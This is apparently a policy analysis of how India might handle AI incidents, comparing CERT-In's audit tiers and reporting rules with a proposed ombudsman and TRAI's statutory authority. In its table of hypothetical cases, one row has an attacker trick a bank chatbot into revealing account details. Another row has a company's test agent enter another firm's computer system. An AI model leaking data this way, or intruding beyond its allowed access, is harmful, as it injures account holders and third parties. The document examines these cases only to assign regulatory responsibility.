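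The tier determines how deep, frequent and independent the audits are. It also affects how much documentation the organisation keeps, how closely people supervise the system, and what monitoring, reporting and outside assurance apply. A tool that summarises public documents would probably rank near the bottom, with lighter and less frequent audits. An agent that approves loans without human review would probably rank much higher, because it uses sensitive data and acts with little supervision. The lender should then expect more frequent audits by people independent of the team that built it. These examples are illustrative and do not come from CERT-In.

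Some measures apply in every tier. Business Standard reported that audits should cover nine domains, including governance and accountability, data quality and privacy, model risk, bias and fairness, and explainability. Organisations must report AI-related security incidents within six hours, keep logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of all AI components, so that investigators can reconstruct the order of events. They should be able to trace and independently verify training data, configurations, prompts and changes to the system. This advice addresses the gap in the Directions about which AI records to keep, but a company that ignored the part on prompts would not necessarily be breaking the Directions.

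CERT-In's AI security audit guidelines hold small companies and start-ups to the same standards as large ones for any system in the high or critical risk tier, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). There is a good argument for this, since a flawed model in a hospital is just as dangerous when a small company built it. But independent audits cost a start-up a much larger share of its revenue than they cost a bank. Some small developers may avoid high-risk uses, or rate their own systems' risk too low to escape the cost. For general cyber security, by contrast, CERT-In has a separate list of 15 basic controls for small businesses.

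The guidelines' legal force is less clear. Hindustan Times found that the document does not include the legal provision under which CERT-In issued it, the date it takes effect or the consequences of ignoring it. CERT-In also cited no legal provision for the new measures in its May and June documents. By contrast, the law firm AZB & Partners (2025) traced the authority for the 2025 audit guidelines to section 70B and to the 2013 rules, which require CERT-In to provide services related to security audits. CERT-In could rely on the same provisions for AI audits.

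That would not make every measure enforceable. The Directions already impose the six-hour deadline and the basic duty to keep logs, and a company that breaches them can face the section 70B penalty. The four tiers, the nine audit domains and the traceability measures are not binding unless CERT-In adopts them in a direction under section 70B(6). Until then, they are most likely to take effect indirectly. CERT-In's approved auditors may use them as a checklist, and regulators or government buyers may require them.

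CERT-In would find it difficult to enforce rules on bias and fairness, even through a direction. Checking whether an attacker has biased a model by tampering with its training data is security work, but bias from other causes is probably outside CERT-In's powers.

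## Whether CERT-In or a new body should handle AI incidents

The major proposals all leave cyber incidents with CERT-In. They differ on who should receive reports of AI harm when nobody has broken into a computer, and on whether that body should be able to punish anyone. The 2025 guidelines rely on existing agencies, with CERT-In monitoring security weaknesses and sectoral regulators keeping local records of harm.

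### The ombudsman proposal

*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), from the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, is the most detailed alternative. It proposed an independent ombudsman to oversee a federated national database, because AI incidents have no enforcement agency like CERT-In. Raju and Ravindran considered CERT-In's reporting rules insufficient because AI also causes "intangible harms" that go beyond conventional cyber threats. Ravindran also headed the committee that drafted the 2025 guidelines, which came out a month later and included a federated database but no ombudsman.

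The ombudsman would cover physical, financial, reputational, psychological and environmental harm, violations of rights, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats to national security. It would also cover cyber incidents involving AI, such as deepfake fraud, poisoned training data and stolen models. Organisations must already report many of these to CERT-In, and Raju and Ravindran did not divide them between the two bodies. Their process would work as follows:

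1. Developers, deployers and providers of high-risk AI systems must report incidents. Those responsible for other systems, and members of the public, may report through a website or WhatsApp, anonymously if they prefer.
2. An analyst checks the report and rates its severity and impact, even if the reporter has no proof.
3. Editors remove identifying details and publish the incident in the database.
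4. The organisation responsible and the regulator for its sector each receive a note about the incident.
5. The organisation publishes an alert and explains to the regulator and the ombudsman's team what it has done. The regulator decides on any penalty, which could be a fine or an order to withdraw the system.

The paper leaves most of the deadlines open. The experts whom Raju and Ravindran consulted wanted the database to be used at first only to collect incidents, then to monitor them, and only later to regulate. Compulsory reporting would need legislation, and India has no legal definition of a high-risk AI system. CERT-In's new audit tiers could be a starting point for one, but they focus on security, so they might underrate the risk of a model that is secure but unfair.

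Raju and Ravindran also described a September 2025 framework from the National Cyber and AI Center that would give CERT-In more work. Under this proposal, organisations would notify CERT-In of AI incidents within six hours and be able to roll back a faulty system automatically within 15 minutes.

### A reporting standard and a statutory authority

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the telecoms department, has worked on what an AI incident report should contain, and put a draft standard out for consultation in May 2025. Agarwal, who works at the centre, and Nene argued in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) that existing databases lack the detail and common structure needed for consistent analysis. They proposed a single set of fields, including one for severity.

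According to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*, a report under the draft would give the AI application involved, the cause, the location, the sector affected and the severity of the harm. The aim was to learn from incidents without penalising the people who reported them. The centre planned to begin with telecoms and digital infrastructure and extend the standard to other sectors. India's telecoms department has also worked on a similar schema for broadband cable networks at the ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, and submitted a *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC* (2026) there in June. Adopting such a format would not settle who should receive the reports, because CERT-In, an ombudsman or a regulator could use it.

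The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI, 2023) had made a more ambitious proposal in July 2023, recommending an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India (AIDAI), to regulate AI in every sector. High-risk uses that directly affect people would carry legally binding obligations. AIDAI would write regulations and define principles of responsible AI, but on enforcement it would only monitor and make recommendations. Its listed functions do not include incident reporting, but it could probably create a reporting duty through its regulations. TRAI also warned that too many statutory bodies cause confusion, and recommended that TRAI itself do AIDAI's work under an amended TRAI Act.

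The government has not set up AIDAI. In August 2025 TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said the recommendations were still with the government, according to Lokmat Times' *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review; MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI* (2025). No decision has become public since. The proposal came at a bad time. According to Carnegie India (2024), the government had told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI. In March 2024 it told companies to seek permission before deploying certain models, then withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism.

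### The return of legislation

Officials still preferred to rely on existing law in December 2025. The MeitY secretary, S. Krishnan, said then that the government was inclined to avoid new AI rules unless they were absolutely necessary, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations, will use DPDP Act* (2025). Four months later, senior officials told Aryan that the AIGEG would push for a unified legal framework. The framework would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. It would limit what AI products may do and create regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. The officials were unnamed, so the plan is better evidence of the direction of discussions than of what a bill would contain.

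By July, Krishnan had come to support a separate AI law but would not say when it might appear, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). In September, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that incidents involving AI agents had renewed the debate over binding oversight and independent testing. Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026) called for a risk-based law that holds the state to the same standard as business. A Hindustan Times opinion piece argued for a working AI Safety Institute. Industry experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) agreed that India needed its own framework but disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough.

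The government has not announced who would receive incident reports under a new law. On 8 October Vaishnaw said that industry must take primary responsibility for tackling AI's risks and that legislation alone could not govern the technology, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Those remarks are consistent with a law that creates no new regulator.

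### Powers, speed and expertise

CERT-In can already demand logs, and the 2013 rules require it to operate 24 hours a day. Raju and Ravindran acknowledged that the ombudsman's team would have no direct access to a model's or application's logs, so it would need the deployer's help to verify some complaints. Unless Parliament gave the ombudsman the power to demand evidence, a company could obstruct an investigation by refusing to provide it.

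Round-the-clock operation matters most during an attack, but even then it does not guarantee a quick answer, since CERT-In's stated standard is to acknowledge reports within two working days. When a model has been treating people unfairly for months, speed matters less, and investigators need data on many decisions and someone who can judge whether the differences between groups are justified.

The strongest argument for a new body concerns the expertise needed to assess AI incidents. Raju and Ravindran argued that conventional incident response assumes a system has either failed or not, and mostly leaves the repair to IT staff. But a biased model can run without any technical fault, so they wanted lawyers, social scientists and experts from each sector to help assess incidents.

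One argument for the existing system is that the Reserve Bank already understands lending and medical regulators understand hospitals. But Raju and Ravindran noted that some sectors have no regulator, and for those they would turn to the relevant government department. A department may be able to handle a single complaint, but without a regulator's powers or staff it would struggle to run the kind of local database that the guidelines envisage.

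The ombudsman's staffing looks thin for a national system holding confidential reports. Its analysts, editors and managers would work full-time, but the advisory committee and the engineers running the database would be part-time. CERT-In publishes no headcount, so outsiders cannot tell whether it could take on more work. CERT-In will need AI expertise whatever happens to the wider proposals, because IBM classified 26 per cent of malicious breaches in India as AI-generated, according to Nadkarni.

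### Compulsory and penalty-free reporting

CERT-In's six-hour rule is meant to provide basic facts quickly so that the agency can contain an attack and warn others. The proposed incidents database has a different purpose and depends on frank accounts of what went wrong, which companies are less likely to give if they fear punishment.

Many incidents would fall under both systems. Suppose a bank discovers a leak from its chatbot, misses CERT-In's deadline and reports the leak candidly to the database a month later. That report could be evidence of an offence under section 70B. The promise of penalty-free reporting would not protect the bank, because non-binding guidelines cannot override the Act.

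The ombudsman model has a similar problem. Published entries would be anonymous, but a sectoral regulator would have to know which company was responsible before imposing a fine. A company that reported its own mistake would therefore inform the body that could punish it. Raju and Ravindran suggested giving companies credit scores for resolving incidents, but this reward is small compared with the risk of a fine.

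Making all reporting voluntary would not solve this. Raju and Ravindran surveyed seven international databases and trackers and found that the lack of compulsory reporting by AI organisations led to under-reporting. A better compromise would be a short compulsory notice for serious incidents, followed by a fuller account that the authorities could not use to punish the reporter.

CERT-In could give organisations that report incidents some protection without a new law. Under section 70B(8), a court can hear a case under the section only if an officer authorised by CERT-In makes a complaint, so the agency could announce that it will not seek to prosecute organisations that report late but in good faith. The announcement would not bind other regulators or prevent a customer from suing, so full protection would need legislation.

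### Independence from MeitY and public access

MeitY promotes AI through the IndiaAI Mission and is also CERT-In's parent ministry. Officials might be reluctant to publicise harm caused by a model that the Mission had funded. The risk will grow as the Mission's models come into use. By late July the government had identified 20 proposals for Indian models, according to Nadkarni. The AIGEG combines similar roles, since officials expected it to steer funding towards selected uses of AI and also press for rules to govern them.

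The ombudsman would also face this conflict. Raju and Ravindran called it independent but placed its management board under the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar, so it could receive complaints about models its parent programme had funded. AIDAI would have had more protection as a statutory body, although TRAI also wanted MeitY to be the administrative ministry for AI. A separate statute could protect a new body's appointments and budget from MeitY, which the title of ombudsman alone would not do.

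CERT-In is also harder for the public to scrutinise. In November 2023 the government added it to the list of security and intelligence organisations exempt from most of the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request official records. The exemption does not cover allegations of corruption or human rights violations, but the Central Information Commission must approve the release of information about human rights violations.

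There is good reason to keep weaknesses secret while attackers can still exploit them. But the Act already had exemptions for national security and commercial secrets, and there is much less reason to hide how many people complained about a lending model. If CERT-In hosted the national database, a rejected loan applicant could probably get such figures only if CERT-In chose to publish them or the human rights exception applied. Raju and Ravindran proposed a public database, quarterly reports and a register of the AI systems that government bodies use. CERT-In could publish similar statistics despite its exemption, but the law would not require it to.

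### Three illustrative cases

These cases are hypothetical. The ombudsman column applies only if Parliament has made reporting compulsory for high-risk systems. The last column follows TRAI's 2023 design for AIDAI.

| Case | CERT-In | Ombudsman | Statutory authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing account details | The bank must tell CERT-In within six hours. CERT-In can demand logs and order the bank to act. | The bank must tell the ombudsman if the chatbot is high-risk. The Reserve Bank decides on penalties. | The bank need not tell AIDAI unless AIDAI makes a reporting rule. AIDAI can recommend enforcement. |
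| A lender's model rejects applicants because of their caste, without any breach | Nobody has to tell CERT-In, which probably cannot act. | The lender must tell the ombudsman if the model is high-risk. Applicants may also report. The Reserve Bank decides on penalties. | AIDAI can make binding fairness rules and require the lender to report to it. Another body would have to enforce them. |
| A company's test agent enters another firm's system | The victim must tell CERT-In once it knows. The developer's duty is unclear. CERT-In can demand the developer's logs. | The victim may tell the ombudsman. The developer must do so only if the rules cover models under test. A sectoral regulator, if there is one, decides on penalties. | AIDAI can make rules for testing and require the developer to report to it. Another body would have to enforce them. |

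In the chatbot case, the bank would still have to report to CERT-In under all three models, because neither alternative would repeal the 2022 Directions. A new body would mean a second report, possibly with a different deadline. Raju and Ravindran suggested 72 hours for AI incidents that expose personal data, to match the limit for notifying the Data Protection Board. AIDAI might add little, since TRAI's sample risk table lists chatbots as a low-risk use to which the principle of security and safety does not apply. But TRAI called the table "only suggestive", and a regulator would probably rate a chatbot with access to bank accounts as higher risk.

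The ombudsman would help most with the lending model. A single applicant can rarely tell that caste affected a decision, but a national database might show similar complaints from many people about the same lender. Existing agencies could do something similar if the Reserve Bank kept a local database and accepted complaints from the public. Either way, the Reserve Bank would probably have to obtain the lender's records, because the ombudsman would have no power to demand them. AIDAI could also set fairness requirements for lending models before anyone complained.

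The ombudsman proposal would not cover the test agent. Raju and Ravindran wanted compulsory disclosure of incidents involving AI components "deployed in India", but a model that a company is testing abroad has not been deployed there, even if it enters an Indian computer. TRAI's proposal fits this case better because its principles would apply from design and validation onwards. The AIGEG's planned framework could make reporting a condition of offering AI tools in India, which would give large AI companies a reason to comply. All three approaches would still be hard to enforce against a developer with no Indian business.
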